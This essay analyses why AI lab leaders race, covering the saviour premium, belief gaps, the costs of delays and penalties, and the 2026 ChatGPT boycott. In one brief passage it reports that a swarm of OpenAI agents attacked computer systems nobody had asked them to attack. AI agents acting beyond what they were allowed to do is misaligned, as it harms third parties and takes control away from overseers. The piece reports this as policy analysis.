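Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a percentage point, so a leader's error in guessing the gap could easily be worth more than the company. (These figures compare certainly winning with certainly losing. A short delay puts only part of the premium at stake.)

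Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore strengthen the wish to win. For example, a technology might cost 1 to deploy and be worth 6 to the lab that deploys it, if it is safe. A leader might think their own lab has a 50 percent chance of deploying it safely and the rival 40 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, leading beats following by 3. If the loss would be 100, both choices look terrible, but leading beats following by 12.

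Tan also works out how valuable the technology has to be before a side deploys. With a belief gap, the threshold is

V* = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

In the example with D at 10, the threshold is zero, so the leader would deploy a worthless technology just to stop the rival from deploying one. With D at 100, the threshold is negative.

Convincing a leader that a catastrophe would be even worse than they thought may make them race harder if they still believe their own lab is the safest. Evidence that their lab is no safer than the rival would make beating the rival matter less to them.

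### What the premium leaves out

In the equation, the game ends as soon as one side deploys. This makes the case for a lab that believes it is the safest winner look stronger than it is, because a rival could release its own unsafe system a few months later. Winning helps only to the extent that it prevents that release or makes the rival's system safer.

Suppose a leader thinks their own system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 20 percent. If winning keeps the rival from ever deploying, it lowers the risk by 10 points. If the rival deploys anyway, but the winner's influence and defences halve the rival's risk to 10 percent, the world faces two independent 10 percent risks, or 19 percent in total. The world would have faced 20 percent if the leader had stayed out, so winning lowers the risk by only 1 point, and the premium shrinks accordingly. If the winner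 can do even less about the rival's risk, winning makes things worse.

Most of D, the $100 trillion loss, would fall on other people, and companies don't usually count such losses. A leader who counted only personal or shareholder losses would use a far smaller D and have a far smaller premium. So the premium is largest for leaders who sincerely care about strangers, and they would be the hardest to influence by threatening their sales.

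The equation covers the choice between leading and following, but most demands are for a lab to slow down while staying in the race. Suppose three labs start level, a month's delay would make one lab's system 1 point safer, and that lab's leader sees a belief gap of 10 points. At Gan's main value of κ, the contest sensitivity, the delay cuts the lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. Shifting 1.6 points of probability to a rival that is 10 points more dangerous adds about 0.16 points of overall risk. The lab deploys its safer system in the 31.7 percent of cases where it wins, which removes about 0.32 points. A leader who cared only about avoiding catastrophe should therefore accept the delay.

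In a race close to winner-take-all, with κ at 0.5, the same one-month delay lowers the leader's chance of winning by 10 points. It adds about 1 point of risk and removes only 0.23, so the leader should refuse it. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change either answer, because it multiplies the added and removed risk equally. The answer depends on how much the delay improves safety and how many rivals it allows to overtake the leader.

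### Whether any lab is safest

At most one lab can be the safest. If three labs are equally safe but each leader thinks their own is 10 percentage points safer than the others, then at D = $100 trillion each leader sees a $10 trillion premium. All three race as though that premium were real, when it is actually zero.

The founders could avoid this contradiction if they meant different things by "safe". Altman and Sutskever worried about who would control the technology, Musk's theory at xAI is about what the AI values, and Anthropic concentrates on research and testing. Tan blurs these differences by citing Altman, Musk and Amodei as leaders who justify speed by claiming to be better at safety, a description that contradicts Amodei's own account. The differences also mean that an outside rating can test only part of what each of them believes.

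The broadest recent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France each got an F.

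This gives Anthropic's leaders some outside support for thinking they are more careful than their rivals, and gives Musk none. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But we can't infer the size of the belief gap from the grades, because they combine risk testing with governance and transparency, and each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence. eWeek cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs. The part of the index closest to π is existential safety, which covers how companies are preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company got better than a C− there, and most got a D or worse, so even the safest lab may not be very safe.

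Which rival a leader has in mind also matters. The lab most likely to benefit from a delay is usually the one just behind, though a leader defending a fast pace may talk about the most reckless competitor or about China. Suppose Anthropic's leaders thought OpenAI was 2 points more dangerous than Anthropic and xAI 20 points. If a delay reduced Anthropic's chance of winning, and four fifths of that lost chance went to OpenAI and one fifth to xAI, the relevant gap would be the weighted average, 5.6 points. Someone negotiating over a delay could ask the leaders who they expect to win instead.

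There are also good reasons to distrust anyone's estimate of their own safety. In classic bargaining experiments, people arguing the plaintiff's side of a case predicted a larger award from the judge than people arguing the defendant's side, though both groups had read the same file. A lab's leaders have much more to gain from their conclusion than those volunteers did. In 2023, Anthropic wrote, "Perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development," though it was referring to its forecast of rapid progress, not its own safety.

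In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that 2023 essay, Matuschak complained that the essay never discussed incentives. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, so a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 email is a rare first-hand account of such incentives. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk on who would control AGI because they had thought their equity was good enough.

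Labs may still differ in how dangerous they are, since those that spend more on safety research may well build safer systems. Tan suggests extending the model so that real differences in spending produce the safety gap. A leader who has thought hard about bias could reasonably conclude that their lab is a few points safer, and a gap that small is enough to convince them that they must win the race.

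### The unilateralist's curse

Leaders could overrate themselves even if none of them were selfish or biased. According to Tan's paper, the threshold equation captures this by formalising the "unilateralist's curse". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who care only about the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Because their estimates contain random errors, a harmful action will happen if just one person mistakenly judges it beneficial.

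If each of N people has a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's estimates of it are typically off by about 1. One person alone would go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58 percent.

Tan's algebra holds, but it describes a rush to pre-empt a rival, which is a different problem from the one Bostrom and colleagues model. They assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the saviour premium exists only because the value depends on who wins. In Tan's equation, the winner also collects a prize and nobody makes random errors. Greater danger has opposite effects in the two models. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if the true value of the action falls from −1 to −2, the chance that at least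 one of the five well-meaning people takes it drops from 58 to about 11 percent. In Tan's equation, a worse catastrophe makes the leader keener to act.

A version of the curse does apply to the founding of labs. Suppose many capable people each make an honest but noisy estimate of whether they could build AI more safely than the existing companies. Those with the highest estimates are the most likely to start companies. Their estimates will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the winner of an auction tends to overpay.

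As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest assuming that your estimate is the most optimistic in the group and asking what the truth would probably be in that case. In one of their examples, where both the true values and the errors typically vary by about 1, two people should each act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. By the same reasoning, a founder who thinks their lab is slightly safer than everyone else's should probably treat the gap as zero.

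The curse also works in reverse when a pause needs every lab to take part, because one lab that underestimates the pause's value can block it. With five labs, a worthwhile pause with a true value of 1 would fail 58 percent of the time, even if no lab was thinking about money. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to a majority vote or an existing law in such situations. They also cite the American microbiologists who in 1974 stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines.

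### Whether profit explains it better

A more cynical view is that the leaders' beliefs hardly matter. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums, which only investors and the largest technology companies can supply, and they want a return. If a lab kept putting safety ahead of profit, its backers could take their money and computing power elsewhere. Only labs that act to maximise profit would then remain at the frontier, whatever their founders believe. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's biggest backer, offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

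Altman has more or less accepted the first half of this argument. He testified in May 2026 that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). But needing a lot of money doesn't show that money is the goal, because a leader who sincerely wanted to save the world by winning would also have to raise it.

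Most of what labs do is consistent with either sincere belief or profit-seeking, since both are reasons to train the next model as soon as possible. But labs would respond to pressure differently depending on the motive. If profit explains everything, the saviour premium is zero and a large enough financial loss should change what a lab does. If the beliefs are real, financial losses will have less effect than the company's finances suggest, but good evidence about safety might work better. Anthropic's record is somewhat harder to explain by profit alone. Amodei says the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", yet it went on to overtake OpenAI. Either the sacrifices were small or its backers are more patient than cynics think.

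Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, though he doesn't give Altman or Musk the same credit. He still doesn't want Amodei, or the industry, to set the pace. He argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also argues that Amodei's concern about risk comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

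In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay Karpf was answering, Amodei (2026) had anticipated some of this. He says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this got it accused of hype or regulatory capture, and that society must have a say in how the technology is used. His November essay goes further and outlines a law that would require risk assessments and audits of frontier labs and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Such a law would take some of the decision away from chief executives, including Amodei, but it doesn't fully answer Karpf, who thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own rules even if its leaders mean well.

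Karpf's point holds even if Anthropic is the safest lab, because the saviour premium depends on a number that only the leader can see and that the leader has strong reason to overestimate. Outsiders can correct that number only by watching what the leader does.

### What a leader has given up

The most useful evidence that leaders sincerely hold this belief is a sacrifice that a pure profit-maximiser would have avoided. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic may therefore have passed up the chance to launch the first widely popular chatbot, although nobody knew then how large that market would be. It began deploying Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

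Anthropic's record since then is more mixed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of the company, reports a claim that its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it said advanced the frontier. More recently, it has delayed training its next model.

The saviour premium is a reason to win the race rather than to make money, so a leader who believes in it should give up revenue fairly readily but resist giving up first place. A lab that turns down a lucrative contract has shown that it cares about something besides profit, but we still can't tell how it would respond to a request for a six-month delay. Giving up part of a lead is better evidence of how it would respond, especially when no rival has agreed to do the same.

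Another check is whether leaders still worry about safety when they are in charge. In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever somebody else had control (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Savitt was paid to discredit Musk, but Musk's own testimony helped Savitt's case. Musk said that people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Asked whether xAI suffered from the safety risk he saw in for-profit labs, he said yes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He explained that he objected to turning a nonprofit into a business, not to AI businesses as such. That position is consistent but irrelevant to whether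 xAI is safe.

### What would make a leader stop

A leader who races because they believe their lab is the safest should be able to describe evidence that would change their mind. Anthropic made a fair attempt at this in 2023. It said that if nobody could make very advanced AI safe, its role would be to "sound the alarm" and help prevent anyone from developing it. If the problem looked almost that hard, Anthropic might put its effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. It added that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should always act as if it might be in one of these situations unless it had good evidence otherwise.

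In his latest, shorter version, Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on his own future beliefs, and he gives no test result that would trigger it.

Evidence has changed his mind at least about pace. In September 2026 he wrote that the industry must slow down, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, an admission one would not expect from someone protecting a belief in his own lab's superiority. However, most of the slowdown he asked for would also bind his rivals, and he said that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage.

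A promise to stop is easier to trust when it names a measurement, somebody outside the company who will take it, and a person or body with the power to act on it. Altman planned something like the last of these in November 2015, when he told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI later published. More than ten years later, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind, other than its executives, could halt a deployment. They found no procedure at xAI that connected a failed safety threshold to a release decision. They also wanted Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

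The reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of these labs now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A leader with a large belief gap would want such a condition, but so would a leader who only wanted to avoid losing customers. One could tell the two apart by asking what the lab will do if its own model fails a test that a rival's model has passed, because in that case the belief gap gives the lab no reason to keep going.

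## Calculating how much pressure would change a decision

A lab's leaders have a reason to concede to a demand when the reputational loss they would avoid is at least as large as everything they would give up. If meeting the demand slows the lab, they give up some of their chance of winning the prize. Leaders who think their lab is the safest also count the added danger to the world if a rival wins instead. The change may also have direct costs, such as idle staff or computing power. Leaders who think a delay would make their own system safer need less pressure to concede.

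In symbols, they concede if

R ≥ Δp × (W + D × g) + C − p′ × s × D

R is the reputational loss that conceding would avoid. Δp is the fall in the lab's chance of winning, W is the prize, D is the leaders' estimate of the loss from a catastrophe, g is the belief gap, and C is the direct cost. The last term, the safety gain, depends on p′, the lab's chance of winning after the delay, and on s, how much the delay lowers the risk that the lab's own system causes a catastrophe. The right-hand side is the threshold pressure. If it is negative, the leaders should make the change even without pressure.

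The formula, which puts Gan's lottery and Tan's saviour premium into the give-in rule, is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a real company. It assumes rivals carry on as before. If they all delayed by the same amount, Δp would be zero.

### The price of a six-week delay

Suppose that three labs are level, the prize is $1 trillion, and κ has Gan's main value of 0.075 a month. For now, ignore direct costs and safety. A lab that arrives t months late wins with probability

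p′ = 1 / (1 + 2e^(κt))

A delay of six weeks, or 1.38 months, lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3 percent to 31.1 percent. That loss of about 2.3 percentage points is worth $23 billion. A one-day delay costs about $0.55 billion, which can be used to convert the cost of a boycott into days. A year's delay lowers the chance by 16.4 points, or $164 billion, and a lab that never arrived would lose its whole expected prize of $333 billion.

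The saviour premium quickly raises the cost of delay. If the leaders put D at $100 trillion and see a belief gap of one percentage point, winning is worth another $1 trillion to them, and the six-week delay costs $45 billion. With a gap of ten points, it costs about $250 billion. The gap could plausibly be larger. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, tried to explain Anthropic's position by suggesting that its leaders might see an 80 percent chance of things going well if they moved quickly and 60 percent if anyone else did. With that 20-point gap, the delay costs about $470 billion.

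The table repeats the calculation with κ ten times smaller and twice as large.

| κ per month | One day, no gap | Six weeks, no gap | One year, no gap | Six weeks, 1-point gap | Six weeks, 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | $0.05 billion | $2.3 billion | $20 billion | $4.6 billion | $25 billion |
| 0.075 | $0.55 billion | $23 billion | $164 billion | $45 billion | $250 billion |
| 0.15 | $1.1 billion | $44 billion | $257 billion | $89 billion | $490 billion |

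A lab's loss from delay is nearly proportional to κ when the delay is short, but not when it lasts a year, because a lab in a very sensitive contest soon has little left to lose.

In this kind of contest, a lab's position affects its loss from delay less than one might expect. At the main value of κ, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals loses $26 billion from a six-week delay. That is slightly more than a lab level with them would lose, because the leader has more to lose. A lab that is a year behind loses $14 billion.

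### Six weeks on the calendar

These figures are all for arriving late, but a lab that stops one activity for six weeks may arrive almost on time. One case is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A delay of two or three days would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion in the example, rather than $23 billion.

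A rule that sounds milder can cost much more. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, by about 37 days. The lab keeps using its previous model during each wait, but the lost time adds up over several generations of models. In the example, if only one lab kept the rule, the 37-day delay would cost it about $20 billion. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and cost the lab about $65 billion.

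So the first thing to estimate is how much a demand would delay the lab. A dramatic pause may delay it less than campaigners expect, and a lab that agrees to one may be giving up less than it suggests.

Investors don't seem to have treated Anthropic's announcement as a large loss. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for shares that had recently fallen below their IPO price. Shareholders also have no reason to factor in the saviour premium, which may be most of the loss for a leader who believes in it.

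### When evidence does more than a boycott

Now suppose the leaders think that arriving six weeks later would let them cut their own system's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They would win 31.1 percent of the time after the delay, so with D at $100 trillion the safety gain is

0.311 × 0.001 × $100 trillion = $31 billion

Leaders with no belief gap lose $23 billion of the expected prize by delaying, so they should delay even without pressure. Leaders with a one-point gap lose $45 billion and should refuse, unless delaying would also save them $14 billion in reputational losses. Leaders with a ten-point gap would need a safety gain of about 0.8 percentage points to delay without pressure.

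In this example, persuading the leaders that a delay would make their system another 0.1 points safer has the same effect as threatening them with $31 billion of avoidable losses. Persuading them that their belief gap is one point smaller has the same effect as threatening $23 billion of losses. Few campaigns could threaten a company with losses this large, but a convincing test result might change a leader's estimate by far more than 0.1 points. But leaders can also easily dismiss a difference of 0.1 points.

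Evidence that a delay would help can sway leaders this easily only if they care about strangers. Suppose a leader counts only the company's own loss, and a losing lab is worth a third as much as the prize, as in Gan's main example. A level lab then has about $670 billion at stake. Its leader would accept a six-week delay only if it removed about 11 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.07 points for a leader who counts a $100 trillion loss and has no belief gap. Eleven points in six weeks is about 8 points a month, close to the 8.3 percent that Gan's racing labs require.

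The assumed size of the catastrophe can also change the answer. American regulators generally value a statistical life at $10 million, according to Gilson (2026). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses that value to calculate that a person would be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. For eight billion people, that is $800 trillion for each percentage point, which would put D at $80,000 trillion. The American figure is probably too high for poorer countries, but $100 trillion looks low for the death of everyone.

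At the higher value, leaders with a one-point gap would lose about $18 trillion by delaying six weeks and gain about $25 trillion from the safer system, so they should delay. They refused when D was $100 trillion because of the $1 trillion prize, which hardly matters next to a loss this large. Their decision changes when D reaches about $270 trillion. With a ten-point gap, their decision stays the same however large D is.

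This qualifies Tan's prediction about "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable AI disasters. Tan expects them to leave the race unchanged unless they lead to new liability or a shared prize, and to speed it up when leaders think they are safer than their rivals. That follows if leaders learn from a disaster only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But they might also learn that their own safety tests miss problems, or that another month of testing would catch them. Then s rises or g falls, and either change lowers the threshold.

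Leaders who care only about profit may also slow down if the danger is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or hold development to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival is racing.

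Suppose both firms' profits would grow at 40 percent a year if they raced and 20 percent if they kept pace with safety research. If the danger stays constant, racing forever is better for them only when the yearly hazard is below 0.2, or roughly an 18 percent chance of disaster each year. Above that, both would gain from agreeing to slow down, though they might not keep the agreement. The danger affects the decision in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the leading firm reduces it by pausing, whereas in Tan's basic model it cancels out because holding back doesn't reduce it. Fudenberg and Koh add that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the firms cared at all about losses to society.

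A leader may also see danger in waiting. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, supposes that superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases. If the risk of deploying it falls by 10 percent a year while other threats carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the best time to deploy is when the deployment risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the other threats carry a 1 percent yearly risk, the best time comes sooner, when the deployment risk is still about 9 percent. Actors who mainly want to survive themselves face more threats than humanity as a whole, so they will accept larger risks from deployment. Leaders who see danger in waiting would subtract it from the safety gain, which might leave no net gain.

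### Why Tan's penalty is so large

Tan calculates a far higher figure for the penalty that would make a race safe. A company would have to post capital before deploying its system and would forfeit that capital if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In a winner-take-all race between two sides, the capital would have to be at least 2D, or $200 trillion if D is $100 trillion. That is nearly 9,000 times the $23 billion price of a six-week delay.

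Part of the difference is that a company that delays by six weeks gives up only a small part of its chance of winning, while Tan's penalty has to stop a company that would otherwise win outright. Tan's penalty also has to work for every deployment decision, so it must be large enough that a company never deploys a system unless the two sides together would benefit.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe, costs 1 to deploy, and causes each side a loss D of 10 if it fails. With no penalty, a company in a race will deploy the system if it is worth more than 2, because the shared loss cancels out of the company's decision. The two sides together benefit only if the system is worth more than 22. To stop the company from deploying a system worth just under 22, the penalty has to average almost 10. Since the company incurs the penalty only when the system fails, which is half the time,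 the full penalty has to be 20, or 2D. It has to replace the whole loss that canceled out, including the rival's half.

The figure would be lower under the scheme that Tan describes in words. In that scheme, a company that deploys without a certificate forfeits its capital whether or not anything goes wrong, but under the equation it loses the capital only if the system fails. If forfeiture is certain, the capital can be reduced to 2D times the chance of failure, which is $20 trillion with a 10 percent chance of failure and D at $100 trillion. The doubling is also wrong if D already includes the whole world's losses, as the $100 trillion does here, because it counts the same people's losses twice. Correcting for both brings the figure down to $10 trillion, which no lab could post either.

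Tan accepts that nobody could post 2D for a global catastrophe and treats the result as a direction rather than a target. For a disaster that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, a regulator might actually be able to demand 2D. Tan also argues that a company can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so a penalty for skipping certification should deter the worst outcomes too. That seems right, but Tan also says that a company that expects to win everything may simply pay the penalty.

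Campaigners could usefully copy the timing of the penalty. Nobody can collect a fine or organise a boycott after human extinction, so reputational pressure has to respond to something earlier, such as a lab skipping a test it had promised to run.

Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but he doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". The size of Tan's penalty shows how large this mismatch could be.

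### Where a price can mislead

Six weeks costs $2.3 billion in one corner of the table and $490 billion in the opposite corner. Nobody can say which figure is closer to what a given leader believes, and more careful arithmetic won't settle that.

Economists who study AI risk have the same difficulty. Jones ran 10 million simulations of how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk, each with different assumptions. Gilson reports that the best level of spending came out at slightly more than 8 percent of national income, but was zero in about a third of the simulations. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates what one-time chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for AI's benefits. People who aren't very risk averse should accept 33 percent. More risk-averse people should accept 2 percent or less, but if AI also halves death rates, even quite cautious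 people should accept about 25 percent. A chief executive's attitude to risk could therefore affect a decision more than anything a campaigner can observe.

If a demand doesn't delay the lab, Δp = 0, so the prize and the belief gap drop out of the calculation, whatever their values, and only the direct cost remains.

The formula also uses one probability for two different events. In Gan's lottery, p is the chance of winning the commercial prize. That is the right probability for valuing the prize, but the belief gap matters when somebody deploys a dangerous system, so that term needs the chance of deploying first. The two probabilities can differ because a lab can deploy first and still lose the market later. Suppose that κ is 0.075 for the market but 0.5 for the race to deploy. A six-week delay still costs $23 billion of expected prize, but it lowers the lab's chance of deploying first by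 13 points. With a one-point belief gap, the total is about $155 billion instead of $45 billion. If several labs will deploy regardless of which is first, the saviour premium shrinks and the total moves back towards $23 billion.

The people who run and fund a company don't all hold the same beliefs. Suppose a lab could avoid $30 billion of losses by accepting a six-week delay. An investor who cares only about the prize would put the cost of the delay at $23 billion and accept it. A chief executive with a one-point belief gap would put the cost at $45 billion and refuse. A head of research with the same belief gap, who also thinks the delay would make the system 0.1 points safer, would put it at $14 billion and accept. Which of them prevails depends on who controls the board, who can threaten to leave, and how much the others trust them. Pressure that looks too small to persuade the chief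 executive may still lead others to push for the delay and prevail.

Some motives are hard to express as money. Amodei writes that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, some of which had affected his family, and joined AI because he thought it would become the best way to find them. Someone with that history may feel that more people die with every month of delay. Bostrom (2026) defends a version of this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that for people alive today even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

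One could add those lives to C only if the whole world would have to wait for the treatments. If one lab delays and its rivals don't, someone else may deliver the treatments on time. A leader who wants to be the one to deliver them will still resist the delay. But a leader who comes to think that training the next model would be wrong may stop long before the losses reach any threshold.

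## Measuring what boycotts and scandals have cost AI companies

In the worked example, a lab that is level with two rivals loses about $0.55 billion by arriving a day late and $23 billion by arriving six weeks late. To compare a boycott with those figures, one has to turn it into money as well:

loss = people who left because of the dispute × share of them who paid × yearly price × years they stay away

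Companies know most of these numbers but seldom publish them. Campaigners and app-tracking firms publish other figures, such as pledge counts and percentage rises in uninstalls, which seem to measure losses but don't fit into the formula. They published many such figures about the ChatGPT boycott in early 2026.

### The ChatGPT boycott

Activists started the QuitGPT campaign in January 2026 after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers also objected that the immigration agency ICE used a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT, Futurism reported. The campaign had little to do with the military at first, and supporters were already citing more than 700,000 participants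 before OpenAI announced the deal that made it famous.

In late February Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. On 27 February it lost its Pentagon contract, and Trump said he would direct federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hours after the talks broke down, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The deal was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Farrant gives this sequence of events in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*.

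The contract let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI insisted in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the deal still ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Many people didn't believe it, and on 2 March OpenAI published extra wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

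Critics therefore won a concession within three days, although many wanted more, and OpenAI kept the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not formally signed it. Legal experts questioned how enforceable it was. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Fortune (2026), said it significantly improved the terms on surveillance but noted that it didn't address autonomous weapons.

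Customer pressure may not explain most of OpenAI's decision to change the contract's wording. OpenAI's own staff were also objecting, and some wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract and report back to them. Three days is also too short for a company to learn how many subscribers have left permanently. The new wording required OpenAI to give up very little, whereas dropping the deal would have meant losing the money and annoying a government that had just cut off its main rival.

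### What the uninstall figures count

The most repeated number from the boycott is a 295 percent rise in ChatGPT uninstalls. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, compared Saturday 28 February with the day before and found that almost four times as many Americans deleted the app on the Saturday. We can't work out from this how much money OpenAI lost, because Lee doesn't give the number of people and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription. The rise would be about 30,000 people if 10,000 had deleted the app on the Friday, and about 300,000 if 100,000 had.

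ChatGPT's usage fell much less. Its daily users in the United States dropped 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, but some of that may be the usual weekend dip. Lee puts them only 2 percent below the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 percent on the Monday.

People kept deleting OpenAI's app after the company changed the contract. According to Sensor Tower's later review (Huang, 2026, in *State of AI 2026*), American uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March at roughly three times their average. If the new wording brought few people back, OpenAI could not have avoided all of its losses with a concession of that size.

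Judging by Lee's figures, Claude had already made most of its climb up Apple's American app chart before Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, rising from 124th place in late January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February. It reached the top on 28 February, and Huang found that it had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by much less than before. New downloads also don't measure how many people use an app, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Axios warned at the time, in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

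ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent higher than a year earlier in March 2026 and 132 percent higher in April, which shows that the boycott was fading by April. Both figures are Sensor Tower's, and The Verge published them in late April in Bonifield (2026), *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*. Some later accounts date the 413 percent figure to May, which makes the boycott seem to have sped up. Bonifield had written "last month", meaning March, but a summary of the article, *ChatGPT growth slows as uninstalls surge ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*, moved the figure to May, which hadn't started when Bonifield was writing. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) has the right month.

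Comparisons with the previous year also exaggerate the anger, because ChatGPT had far fewer users then. Bonifield reports that its monthly users were up 78 percent in April. If the user and uninstall figures cover the same countries, 2.32 times as many uninstalls came from 1.78 times as many users, so uninstalls per user rose only about 30 percent. In March the rate was probably two to three times the previous year's, which is still a big jump.

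### How many people joined

In the first days of March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. According to Farrant, that included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message on social media or signed up on the campaign's website. The claim soon grew to 2.5 million, and FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* describes much the same mixture of actions. Visitors to the website could tick several boxes, only one of which was for having cancelled a subscription. At least 700,000 people had presumably joined before the Pentagon deal, so the deal can't explain the whole count.

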